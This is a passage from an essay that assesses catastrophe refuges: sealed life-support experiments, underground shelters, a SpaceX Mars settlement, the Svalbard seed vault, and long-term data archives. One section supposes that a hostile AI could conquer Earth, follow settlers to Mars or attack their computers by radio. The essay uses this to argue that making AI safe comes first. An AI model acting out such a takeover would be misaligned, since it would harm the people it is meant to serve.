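The second reaction uses four hydrogen molecules for each molecule of carbon dioxide, but splitting enough water to make one molecule of oxygen yields only two. The hydrogen can therefore process only about half of the carbon dioxide, so only about half of the oxygen is recovered. The rest of the carbon dioxide is vented overboard with the methane. Cargo ships bring nearly all the food, along with water and spare parts.

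Recent experiments on the ground have mostly tested people and procedures, not closed life support. *A year in isolation* describes a 366-day simulated Moon mission completed by a crew in Moscow. One of the six crew members in an earlier 254-day stay there left early with an injury, according to *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission*. In October 2025, four volunteers entered NASA's mock Mars base in Houston for a planned 378 days. Injuries like those in Moscow and Arizona are manageable with a hospital nearby, but a crew that could not leave would need its own surgeon and operating room.

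### Why small systems are fragile

The Earth has large reserves of air, water and soil, so most changes in its atmosphere are slow. Small habitats have almost no such buffer. The soil in Biosphere 2 held more than 5,000 times as much carbon as the air, compared with about twice as much on Earth, so microbes could double the carbon dioxide in the air by releasing one five-thousandth of the soil's carbon.

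Carbon dioxide also cycled faster in Biosphere 2 than it does outside. Nelson and colleagues estimate that a molecule stayed in the air there for four days, compared with about three years in the Earth's atmosphere. The concentration averaged 1,060 ppm in June 1992 and 2,466 ppm in December 1991, when there was less light. It also varied by 500 to 600 ppm between day and night, and changed measurably when a cloud passed over. The crew had to limit the buildup in winter, so they stopped making compost, cooled the building at night, and cut back plants that would regrow quickly, storing the cuttings dry so that they would not rot.

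Power cuts leave little time for repairs. When researchers turned off the electricity in Lunar Palace 1 for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by roughly 250 to 310 ppm an hour. At 300 ppm an hour, it would have risen from 600 ppm to 1%, the recommended maximum for a living space, in about 31 hours. After the tests, the air returned to normal within a day.

Adding species does not necessarily make a habitat more stable. Salisbury and colleagues point out that the biologist Clare Folsome sealed algae, shrimp and microbes in glass flasks, some of which still contained living communities decades later. Biosphere 2, with thousands of species, was much less stable. More species provide more potential replacements, but also more organisms that can behave in unexpected ways.

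Machinery may be a greater weakness than biology. In *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*, Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008) write that every breakdown in many years of experiments was technical rather than biological. Unlike a broken pump, a tank of algae can recover on its own, regrowing from a single surviving cell. They conclude that the system will last only as long as its machines. However, their crews never faced a serious plant disease, while disease ruined some of Biosphere 2's crops.

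A refuge that relies on spare parts can maintain its equipment only until they run out. Suppose it has ten identical pumps, each of which lasts five years on average, and has to run for thirty years. It will need about 60 replacements. If the pumps fail at random, it would have to store nearly 80 to be 99% sure of having enough, and even that might not be enough if the spares shared a defect. Making new pumps would require metals, machine tools and electronics, which no sealed habitat has yet produced for itself.

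### Permanently staffed refuges underground

Jebari's proposed refuge would have to solve these problems for about 150 people over several decades. He would choose most residents by lottery, much as American courts choose jurors, and add a small staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners. Food would come from hydroponic crops and fish tanks, water from deep groundwater, and power from a small nuclear reactor. He mentions Toshiba's 4S design, which needs no new fuel for 30 years but had not been built when he wrote.

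*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets a similar standard, called surface independence, under which the best refuge would be completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. None of the habitats described above came close. Biosphere 2 depended on sunlight and outside cooling, and BIOS-3, though underground, depended on a river and a power station.

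Food is the obvious difficulty. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that growing all the food for one person, including animal feed, takes about 56 square metres of crops and 8.5 kilowatts of light. 150 people would need 8,400 square metres and, with modern LED lamps, about 2 megawatts of electricity.

Baum and colleagues suggest making food by chemical synthesis instead, which would use less energy, though the food might taste worse. Germany made edible fat from coal during the Second World War, but people also need protein, vitamins and minerals, and none of the crews described here lived on synthetic food. A refuge that relied on it would need a small chemical factory and spare parts for that too.

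I think simply storing food is a better option than both proposals suggest. Spacecraft designers recycle as much as they can because every kilogram is expensive to launch, but weight hardly matters in a cave. On the figures above, 150 people would eat about 1,000 tonnes of dry food in 20 years, which at half a tonne per cubic metre would fit into a hall 3 metres high and 26 metres square. A food store does take up space, as Baum and colleagues say, but a farm for the same people would take up more than twelve times as much floor. The BIOS-3 team similarly found meat easier to store than to produce.

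A refuge wouldn't need crops for oxygen either. It could get oxygen by splitting groundwater, which by my estimate would take about 50 kilowatts for 150 people, a small fraction of the power for a full farm. Nuclear submarines already make oxygen this way and release their carbon dioxide into the sea. An underground refuge would need another outlet for its carbon dioxide, such as a well-protected vent. A small garden could then provide fresh vegetables and, as Jebari hopes, reduce stress. Food storage works less well beyond 20 or 30 years, because the food loses vitamins and eventually spoils, so a refuge that had to last longer would need a real farm.

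Storing food instead of growing it would also leave a refuge with far less heat to remove. Almost all the electricity used in a refuge ends up as heat, and rock carries it away slowly. Baum and colleagues propose spreading the heat through a network of buried pipes, or building near flowing groundwater or inside ice. Removing the heat from a farm that used 2 megawatts would take about 50 litres of groundwater a second, warming by 10 degrees. In a glacier, the same heat could melt roughly 500 tonnes of ice a day.

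The human side of Jebari's plan is less convincing. The BIOS-3 crews had helped build the habitat and passed tests of health and temperament, while Jebari's residents would be ordinary citizens after a basic screening. He also wants the location to be a state secret. If 150 people left every year, 3,000 former residents would know where it was after two decades.

Besides keeping out infections with long incubation periods, though, permanent staffing has another major advantage: each year's crew would test the refuge, and engineers could fix problems that develop slowly, such as Biosphere 2's loss of oxygen, before anyone's survival depended on the refuge. But this works only if the operators regularly stop all deliveries, because yearly supplies of new food and filters would leave the refuge's ability to work without them untested. No crew has yet lived in a sealed habitat for more than about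 two years, and Biosphere 2's crew needed extra oxygen.

Jebari would also consider a temporary automatic lock, perhaps triggered by a crash in the world's stock markets, to stop frightened residents from opening the doors too soon. The lock might keep an epidemic out, but it could kill the residents if the air supply failed or a fire started. In BIOS-3, every compartment had a door to the outside, and the crew could have escaped in 20 seconds.

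## A self-sufficient settlement on Mars

Crews have lived in sealed habitats for about two years at most, always with power or other help from outside. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, wants a million people to live in such habitats on Mars, partly as a backup in case humanity dies out on Earth. SpaceX calls this "species-level redundancy" in its stock-market filing, quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk’s wants to send a million people to Mars*. Other reasons for going to Mars, such as science or adventure, don't affect whether a settlement would help the species survive.

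### SpaceX's plan in late 2026

According to Fox 29's *Elon Musk unveils SpaceX's latest plans for colonizing Mars*, SpaceX says on its website that a self-sufficient city would need more than a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo. In 2025 the company hoped to send the first cargo in 2026 and people in the early 2030s.

In February 2026, Musk postponed his planned city on Mars. In a post reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, he wrote that SpaceX would first build a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take about six months to arrive. They can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers could learn from their mistakes much faster there. Work on the Mars city would begin in about five to seven years. In December, Kommersant's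 *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported that he hoped to land Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, on Mars without a crew in five to six years.

Musk also has a financial reason to build a Mars colony. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) describes an award of a billion shares that he receives in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. A colony could meet that population target and still depend on Earth for its medicines.

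### When the ships stop coming

In a talk transcribed in Kyiv.news' *Starbase 2025 transkribacia video* (2025), Musk said the decisive point comes when Mars can keep growing even if supply ships from Earth stop coming for any reason. Until a settlement reaches that point, it cannot serve as a backup, because it would die some time after Earth did.

The settlement would last only until the first essential item ran out. If it had enough food for forty years but enough airlock seals for only three, it would last three years.

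A Mars settlement that made most things locally would still depend on Earth. In one example in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a plant on Mars that makes 100 tonnes of products a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. At full output it replaces 84% of imports by weight, but it still needs about 16 tonnes of imported inputs and support every year and would eventually stop without them. Even an outpost with regular supplies needs large reserves, because one missed launch window leaves 52 months between deliveries.

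### Fifty people or a million?

Published estimates of the smallest viable settlement differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because they answer different questions.

| Question | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|
| Can the group avoid harmful inbreeding for a few generations? | 50, as an effective population |
| Can it do so for thousands of years if it controls who has children together? | 98 |
| Can it get all the necessary work done? | 110 |
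| Can it stay genetically healthy after a disaster, with a wide safety margin? | 14,000 to 44,000 |
| Can it make everything an industrial society uses? | About 1,000,000 |

The first figure comes from the geneticist Ian Franklin, who proposed it in 1980 as a rule of thumb for conservation. It refers to the effective population, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised group that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. The real group usually has to be several times larger, since some people have no children and others have many. After t generations, the share of the original variety that remains is:

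(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

After forty generations, or about a thousand years, an effective population of 50 would keep 67% of its genetic variety, and one of 500 would keep 96%. Franklin recommended 500 for long-term survival, so that a species could still adapt to new conditions.

Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year starship voyage and found that an initial crew of 98 had enough genetic diversity, provided the crew followed strict rules against having children with relatives. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) estimated that a starship would need 14,000 to 44,000 people, because he wanted a population that could recover after losing many of its members in an accident. Frozen sperm and embryos, which weigh almost nothing, would reduce the number of founders needed for genetic diversity.

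Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, ignores genetics and counts working hours. He lists what a group cut off from Earth would have to do, from growing food and making metal to raising children, and estimates how much time each task takes. Many tasks get cheaper per person as the group grows. If an air purifier needs 1,000 hours of maintenance a year, that is half a working year for a lone settler but ten hours each for a hundred people. In simplified form, the settlement is viable when:

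Σ tᵢ / sᵢ(n) ≤ h

Here tᵢ is the time that task i would take someone living alone, sᵢ(n) is a "sharing factor" that rises with the number of settlers n, and h is the time one person has for work. For Mars, Salotti finds that the two sides balance at 110 people. The hours are rough estimates, and the result depends heavily on how simply the settlers are willing to live and how long their equipment lasts. These settlers could not run a modern electronics industry. Hanson's minimum of one hundred survivors is similar, but his survivors would be on Earth and would not have to manufacture air.

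All these estimates also assume that people can have healthy children on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* reports that 67% of Earth's gravity was the lowest level tested that preserved certain muscle functions in mice. Nobody has studied a human pregnancy or childhood in low gravity.

### Why industry needs the most people

SpaceX's figure of a million people is a round number, not the result of a published model. The reasoning behind it is sound, though, because a settlement must eventually replace every machine it depends on, including the machines that make other machines. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk*, Musk told the All-In Summit that Mars would need "all the ingredients of civilization" and might have them in 25 to 30 years.

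*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates part of what self-sufficiency would require for 1,000 residents. If the population grows by 1% a year, it needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person per year, mostly to replace what wears out. Making this equipment on site would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, or 19.5 kilowatts per person, roughly fourteen times the average in the United States. At the same rates, a million people would need 1.8 million tonnes of equipment a year and the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors.

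Wear also limits how large a settlement can become. If P tonnes of equipment arrive or leave the factories each year, and a fraction δ of the existing stock K wears out, the stock changes at the rate:

dK/dt = P − δK

The stock therefore levels off at P/δ, however long deliveries continue. In the paper's example, deliveries of 3,000 tonnes a year build up the target stock in about 13 years, instead of the nine it would take if nothing wore out. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the stock never reaches the target.

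New Zealand has more than five million people, breathable air and plenty of farmland, yet it imports almost all its medicines and the parts for its power stations. Five million people might still be able to make them, since a country with cheap imports has little reason to try. A Mars settlement could also store decades' worth of computer chips, which are light, and use robots for much of the work, so it may need fewer than a million people. But robots wear out too, and the gap between 110 people and a full industrial economy is enormous.

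### A backup that might arrive too late

A settlement can't protect against a catastrophe that strikes before the settlement is self-sufficient. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* assumes, for illustration, a 1% chance that everyone on Earth will die in the next hundred years, with the risk spread evenly over that time. If a self-sufficient settlement would survive such an event 90% of the time, having one today would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. The reduction would be 0.63 points if the settlement took thirty years, the slow end of Musk's estimate, and 0.36 points if it took sixty.

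The paper describes research stations and trial factories as realistic within 10 to 20 years, but concludes that nobody can yet say when a settlement could become fully independent. If the worst dangers are concentrated in the next few decades, even the 0.63 is too generous.

The paper also puts into a formula its demand that a settlement beat the alternatives for each particular threat. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, q the chance that the settlement would survive it, and e the share of the risk that prevention or a refuge on Earth would remove. The extra benefit of going to Mars is then:

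p × (q − e)

If e is as large as q, a more expensive settlement has no advantage as a backup. Suppose the extra cost is one-thousandth of the value placed on avoiding extinction. With q at 0.9 and e at 0.5, the Mars settlement is worth the extra cost only if p is above 0.25%. If q is only 0.6, p must be above 1%.

One general reason to expect e to be high is that any habitat that could run on Mars without imports could also run in Antarctica or under a mountain. A site on Earth would have normal gravity, require no six-month voyage and have outside air that people could filter and breathe, so the advantage of Mars would be its distance.

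Musk has named a target price of $100,000 per tonne delivered to Mars, which is far below anything possible today. At that price, delivering one million tonnes would cost $100 billion, excluding the cargo itself. By comparison, Turchin and Green guess that a giant submarine "ark" for 2,000 to 5,000 people, able to stay independent for decades, would cost between $20 billion and $100 billion.

Supporters of a Mars city can reply that the comparison is unrealistic because investors who buy SpaceX shares would not otherwise pay for submarine arks. They can also argue that people who move to Mars to build a new society would have stronger reasons to keep it running than staff would have to maintain a government bunker. The point about investors is fair for private money but does not apply to public funds.

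### Asteroids

Distance would fully protect a settlement on Mars from an asteroid that struck Earth, since no asteroid can hit both planets. But the danger is small. Impacts like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happen roughly once in a hundred million years, and astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids that come near Earth. None of those they have found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

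Deflecting smaller objects is becoming practical. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid about 160 metres wide and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes. The mission cost about $325 million, so $100 billion would pay for about 300 such missions. An object ten kilometres wide would be over 200,000 times heavier and much harder to move.

That leaves large comets, which could arrive with little warning. The same $100 billion would build between 5 and 50 of Jebari's underground refuges, depending on which of his cost estimates is right. Their residents would come out onto a damaged planet, but it would still have oceans, oxygen and normal gravity, and would be far easier to live on than Mars.

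### Nuclear war

A settlement on Mars would escape the blast, fallout and soot of a nuclear war. But it would probably lose its supplies immediately, because the war could destroy the launch sites and factories it depended on. Nuclear war is therefore one of the most likely reasons for supply ships to stop.

However, it is a poor argument for leaving Earth. In the largest war that Xia and her colleagues modelled, more than five billion people would go without food, but well over a billion would still have enough to eat. Survivors would need food more than they would need a distant colony. At $250 a tonne, $100 billion would buy 400 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 1.8 billion people for a year, although storage would cost extra and buying that much would push up the price.

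Settling space might make war more dangerous. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the technology for diverting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Any risk that a settlement creates reduces its net benefit.

### Pandemics and mirror bacteria

Mars would be very well protected against an ordinary pandemic. The six-month voyage is longer than any quarantine an island has imposed, and most infections would become apparent on the way. Only an infection with a very long incubation period, such as HIV, would be likely to get through. But a remote island or a submarine at sea provides much of the same protection now, at far lower cost.

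The case for a Mars settlement is stronger for mirror bacteria, which could permanently contaminate Earth's soil and air. People in shelters might never be able to leave. On Mars, a leaking habitat would lose air to the near-vacuum outside instead of drawing microbes in. The settlers would still have to keep mirror bacteria from arriving on ships, including any that left before scientists on Earth noticed the danger.

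For $100 billion, governments could buy the materials for about two million of Horn's shelters, with room for nearly 13 million people. Each shelter would hold only a year's food. After that, its occupants would need sealed farms and factories like those of a Mars settlement. These would be easier to build on Earth than on Mars, but preventing the catastrophe would be cheaper than building them in either place.

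### Would AI follow people to Mars?

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Musk's rocket factory. Accounts of their conversation differ. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk gave world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as reasons for going to Mars. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

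In a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, excerpted by Taylor, Hassabis called his own work on superintelligent AI the most important project in the world. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis said that the AI would follow people there, but Musk maintained that in some scenarios it wouldn't. The investor Peter Thiel retold the story in a 2025 interview, quoted by New Savanna (2025), and said Musk didn't absorb Hassabis's point until 2024. Isaacson's account partly supports this, since in 2023 Musk was still talking about building a Mars colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth, and said that threat made getting there "far more pressing".

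The argument that an AI could follow people to Mars is strong, whoever made it. An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth would presumably control Earth's rockets, and machines are easier to send to Mars than people because they need no food, air or return journey. If the AI had a reason to search for survivors, distance would delay its ships by months, or by a couple of years if it had just missed a launch window. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the AI could attack the settlement's computers almost immediately.

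A dangerous AI might not need to travel from Earth to threaten a settlement on Mars. A settlement short of workers would rely on automation for its air, power and factories, probably using software developed on Earth. Isaacson mentions the surface of Mars as one of the places where advanced AI would be expected to work. If the same AI systems ran both planets, a flaw that made them dangerous on one could make them dangerous on the other, just as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed together.

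Musk is right that there are exceptions. An AI might release a pathogen or start a nuclear war and then stop working when the power grid collapsed. Distance would help the settlement in that case, because the remaining threat would be the aftermath of a pandemic or a war. An AI might also have goals that concerned only Earth, but the settlement would be safe only as long as the AI stayed indifferent to a human society that might one day threaten it. Refuges on Earth would do no better against an AI that was looking for them, so $100 billion would be better spent on making AI systems safe before they could threaten either planet.

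## The Svalbard seed vault and archives of human knowledge

Survivors of a global catastrophe would need crops to grow and, eventually, the knowledge to rebuild industry. Seeds and documents are far easier to protect than people because they don't need air or social contact and are easy to copy. The best-known store of seeds or documents is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. It has helped one research centre rebuild its seed collection after a war.

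### Spare copies in the permafrost

Plant breeders rely on gene banks, cold stores that keep seeds of many thousands of crop varieties. A barley that nobody grows any more may resist a new disease. The world has as many as 1,750 gene banks, but many are short of money, and a war, a fire or a broken freezer could wipe out varieties that exist nowhere else.

The vault stores duplicate seeds for gene banks free of charge. A gene bank dries the seeds, seals them in foil pouches and sends them to Svalbard in boxes. NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint gene bank, places the boxes in chambers at the end of a 120-metre tunnel. Cooling machines keep the chambers at −18 °C, the international standard for long-term storage. If the machines stopped, the surrounding permafrost would still keep the seeds a few degrees below zero. Seeds age only about twice as fast at −3 °C as at −18 °C, according to a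 formula developed by the seed scientists Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts. A long power cut would therefore shorten the seeds' lives without ruining the collection.

Each gene bank still owns the seeds it has deposited, and nobody else can withdraw them. In November 2026 the Svalbard Global Seed Vault website listed 1,417,799 samples of 6,587 species from 135 depositors. The vault has room for about 4.5 million samples. Recent depositors include countries at war. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent 773 samples in October, and NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* describes 1,884 samples that Sudanese staff rescued from their country's civil war.

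Some important crops are missing from the vault. Farmers grow bananas, cassava and most potatoes from cuttings or tubers, because plants grown from seed would differ from their parents. Gene banks have to keep these varieties as living plants, as tissue in test tubes, or as tissue frozen in liquid nitrogen, all of which need regular attention.

The Svalbard vault mainly serves gene banks, which need variety more than quantity. The press often calls it the "doomsday vault", but it would be a poor source of seed for survivors trying to start farming. A typical packet holds about 500 seeds, which for wheat is roughly 20 grams. If every seed sown returned thirty, a group that opened one packet would need three harvests to build up half a tonne. Opening a thousand packets would cut this to one harvest, but the group would first have to reach an Arctic island and work out which varieties suited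 its own climate. A few sacks of ordinary seed grain in a refuge would be more useful.

### How ICARDA got its seeds back

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its gene bank at Tel Hadia, about 30 kilometres south of Aleppo in Syria. It held about 141,000 samples of wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and other crops, many of them from the region where farming began. When the war started in 2011, ICARDA had already sent more than 100,000 duplicates to Svalbard. Its staff shipped another 14,000 during the fighting, between 2012 and 2014. By the time the last of them had to leave, 83% of the collection was duplicated in Svalbard. They also sent to Turkey about 14,000 samples that had no duplicate anywhere else.

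In 2015, ICARDA asked for the return of its seeds. The first shipment was 128 crates, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015). NordGen's records show that ICARDA withdrew about 38,000 samples that year, 54,000 in 2017 and 24,000 in 2019, which together were nearly everything it had deposited. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that all the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well.

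The packets were too small to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to multiply the seeds at new sites in Lebanon and Morocco. From 2016 its staff regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. Wheat and barley were fairly easy to regrow, but plants that cross-pollinate had to grow in separate cages so that neighbouring varieties would not mix, and 200 of the cages used bumblebees. By September 2020 ICARDA had returned 81,000 fresh duplicates to Svalbard. Its two new gene banks together held slightly more samples than its old one in Syria had, but regrowing everything will take until about 2030.

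ICARDA's gene bank is the only one that has had to rebuild from the vault, and the rebuilding went well. But the vault supplied only the seeds. ICARDA also needed trained staff, fields, safe countries to move to and more than ten years of funding, all of which remained available because the disaster was confined to Syria. Withdrawing the seeds in three batches was prudent, because withdrawing them all at once would have left much of the collection without a copy in Svalbard while the new plants were growing.

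### Meltwater and ageing seeds

After heavy rain in October 2016, water ran into the vault's entrance tunnel but did not reach the seeds. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Water intrusion at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2017) said that pumps were working around the clock to remove any water that entered. The designers had counted on the permafrost to keep the tunnel dry. Åsmund Asdal, who coordinates the vault for NordGen, said in the Sierra Club's *Is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault Truly Impregnable?* that nobody had intended to make it "climate change-proof".

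Some of the heat came from the vault's equipment. Crop Trust's *Press statement on the seed vault* explains that the builders moved a transformer out of the tunnel and planned drainage ditches on the mountainside. They then replaced the tunnel with a watertight concrete one and put the remaining machinery in a separate building. High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete* adds that they laid pipes that can refreeze the ground around the entrance if it warms. The work finished in 2019. The vault had needed pumps after eight years and a new entrance after eleven, though many people had imagined it could run unattended.

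The seeds also age. Estimates of how long they last at −18 °C range from decades for some crops to well over a thousand years for others, but these are extrapolations from shorter tests. In 2025 NordGen finished setting up an experiment to test these estimates directly. It placed identical samples of 14 crops in the vault, and staff will remove some every ten years, starting in 2030, to see how many seeds still germinate.

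Depositors are responsible for replacing old samples. They have to test the seeds in their own collections, regrow them when too few germinate, and send fresh duplicates to Svalbard. NordGen expects this work to become crucial in the coming years and wants international funding for it. Gene banks that had trouble paying for their first shipment may also have trouble paying for replacements.

### South Korea's 858 terabytes

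Digital files are much easier to duplicate than seeds, but someone still has to copy them. On 26 September 2025, workers at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement so that a battery fire could not spread to the computers. One battery sparked and set the room on fire. All 709 government systems in the building stopped, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

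State auditors later blamed unregistered subcontractors, who had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks. The *Herald Business* newspaper (2026), which reported the auditors' findings, says the centre's managers also asked firefighters to hold back on using water because they feared damaging the network. About three hours passed before the firefighters used water.

The worst loss was G-Drive, an online store that 125,000 officials used for their work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives its size as 858 terabytes. The interior ministry had told officials to save their files there instead of on their own computers, which removed many accidental copies that might have helped with recovery. The auditors found that the data centre had left G-Drive out of its backups because the drive held a large volume of "unstructured" data,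 meaning documents and images rather than databases.

The amount of data is a weak excuse for not having a copy. All of it would have fit on forty-eight standard 18-terabyte magnetic tapes, which would have cost roughly $5,000, and a single tape drive could have filled them in about 25 days. Keeping the copy current would have cost more, but even a year-old copy would have saved a great many files.

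Other systems had backups that burned with the originals. For 237 of the 709 systems, the centre kept the backup and the original in the same server room. In the beta-factor model, β for a fire there was close to 1. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 systems the fire destroyed had a disaster-recovery server. One government body had asked for such protection for a top-priority system in March 2024, but the centre refused to build any until it had settled its general policy.

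The government had all 709 systems running again by 30 December, 95 days after the fire, but the contents of G-Drive are permanently lost. Officials could piece together some of their work from emails, printouts, recent files on their own computers and formal documents in a separate records system.

Choi (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, describes a plan to make the most important systems recoverable within an hour. The Daejeon centre is due to close by 2030. The committee's 2026 budget allots an average of 16 billion won (about $12 million) to each of the 13 systems that will run at two sites simultaneously, and 0.8 billion won to each of the 121 systems that will only copy their data to another site. The 13 systems are probably larger, so the comparison is rough, but copying a system's data seems to be many times cheaper than running the system at two sites.

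### Why repair matters more than extra copies

A second copy does not last forever either. What matters over long periods is how quickly somebody notices that a copy has gone and replaces it. Let MTTF, the mean time to failure, be the average life of one copy. Let MTTR, the mean time to repair, be the average time between losing a copy and replacing it. If two copies fail independently, and are no more likely to fail when old than when new, the average time until both are gone is:

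mean life = 1.5 × MTTF + MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

The first term is how long the pair lasts if nobody checks it. On average, one copy fails after half an MTTF, and the other lasts another full MTTF. The second term is the gain from repair. A copy fails every MTTF/2 on average, but the pair is lost only if the remaining copy also fails before the repair is complete, which happens about MTTR/MTTF of the time. When repair is fast, the second term is so large that engineers usually ignore the first.

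For two copies that each last ten years on average, the results are:

| Average time to replace a lost copy | Average life of the pair |
|---|---|
| Never replaced | 15 years |
| 1 year | 65 years |
| 1 month | about 600 years |
| 1 week | about 2,600 years |

Adding copies is a poor substitute for repairing them. If nobody checks ten copies, the last one fails after an average of only 29 years. Reaching 2,600 years without any repair would take more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. Since 1999, libraries have combined copying with repair through LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system from Stanford University. Each library keeps its own copy of the same journals, and the computers regularly compare the copies and repair any damaged ones.

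The formula overestimates how long a pair of copies will last if a single event can destroy both. If 5% of failures destroy both copies at once, the pair will last less than 200 years on average, however quickly people replace individual losses. The formula also assumes that a copy's age doesn't affect its chance of failure, but seeds and film deteriorate, so two copies from the same year may fail at about the same time.

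In a sealed vault that nobody reopens, there is no repair at all. The chance that at least one of n copies is still there after t years is then:

P = 1 − (1 − e^(−t/MTTF))ⁿ

Two hard disks that last an average of ten years have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preserving anything for a century. Two copies on a material that lasts an average of 1,000 years have a 99% chance. Ordinary data centres can use short-lived disks as long as people are there to replace them, but an archive meant to outlast a collapse needs a durable material.

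The Svalbard vault works well now because it and the gene banks can replenish each other. If a global catastrophe closed all the gene banks, the vault's seeds would age without being replaced, and crops with long-lived seeds would have much better prospects than those with short-lived seeds.

### Film, nickel and glass

Several organisations have built archives for readers centuries or more from now. The archives' projected lifetimes, like those of the seeds, are based on accelerated tests or the known properties of the material.

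| Archive | Capacity | Projected lifetime | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault (film) | 21 terabytes on 186 reels | 500 to 1,000 years or more | A magnifier for the guide, a scanner and computer for the code |
| Lunar Library (nickel) | About 30 million pages on 25 thin discs | Millions of years or more | A spacecraft, then a microscope for the first 60,000 pages and a computer for the rest |
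| Project Silica (glass) | 4.8 terabytes on a plate 12 cm square | More than 10,000 years | A specialised microscope, a computer and decoding software |

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, copied its active public projects in February 2020. The Norwegian company Piql recorded them on polyester film as patterns of tiny dots, and the reels are now stored about 250 metres inside a disused coal mine on the same island as the seed vault. A human-readable guide in five languages explains how to decode the patterns. GitHub also planned a reel of readable material on how computers work and how they are made. The dry, cold mine suits the film, but a war over Svalbard could cut off both the archive and the seed vault.

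The Arch Mission Foundation, an American charity, sent the first copy of its Lunar Library to the Moon on the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed there in April 2019. The foundation thinks the discs probably survived. Another copy burned up in January 2024 when the Peregrine lander fell back to Earth, and a further archive reached the Moon a month later on Odysseus, which landed and tipped over. The archives will not rust or rot on the Moon, but no one will repair them. Survivors would need a space programme to reach them, so the library makes more sense as a message to some distant successor than as a guide to rebuilding industry.

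Microsoft's Project Silica uses a laser to make microscopic marks in 301 layers inside a glass plate two millimetres thick. Based on the figures in the table, 179 plates could have held all of South Korea's lost files. Glass withstands water, magnets and considerable heat, which makes it an attractive backup for a functioning society. To survivors of a collapse, a plate would look like slightly cloudy glass. To read it, they would have to know that it held data, then build the microscope and write the software.

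Denser storage generally takes more equipment to read. A printed book holds about a megabyte of text, and anyone who knows the language can read it in daylight. For instructions on farming, medicine and simple tools, books on good paper would probably be more useful to the first few generations of survivors than any of these archives. Readable labels help too. NordGen has attached film with details of the samples to every seed box that arrived up to 2023, so the collection no longer depends entirely on an online database.

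### What weapons designers could not write down

Even a perfectly legible archive would not fully preserve tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice, such as a cook's sense of when dough is ready. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge matters even in a field as mathematical as bomb design.

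MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer models of an explosion were only approximations, so designers had to know when to trust them. They learned this over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. The two researchers concluded that if testing and design stopped for long enough, that judgement would die out with the people who had it. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", and a later generation would have to reinvent them.

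History offers some support. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in spring 1943 and tested its first bomb a little over two years later, in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test a close copy until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet after deciding to build a bomb in January 1947, it still took more than five years to test one, in October 1952.

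These delays are hard to interpret because both countries also had to produce uranium or plutonium, which takes years whatever the designers know. In an American experiment in the 1960s, by contrast, the Livermore laboratory gave a few young physicists with no weapons experience access only to public information, and in about three years they produced a design that experts considered credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the skills of machinists and chemists. But it suggests that able people with good general training can recover a lot from books once they know that something is possible.

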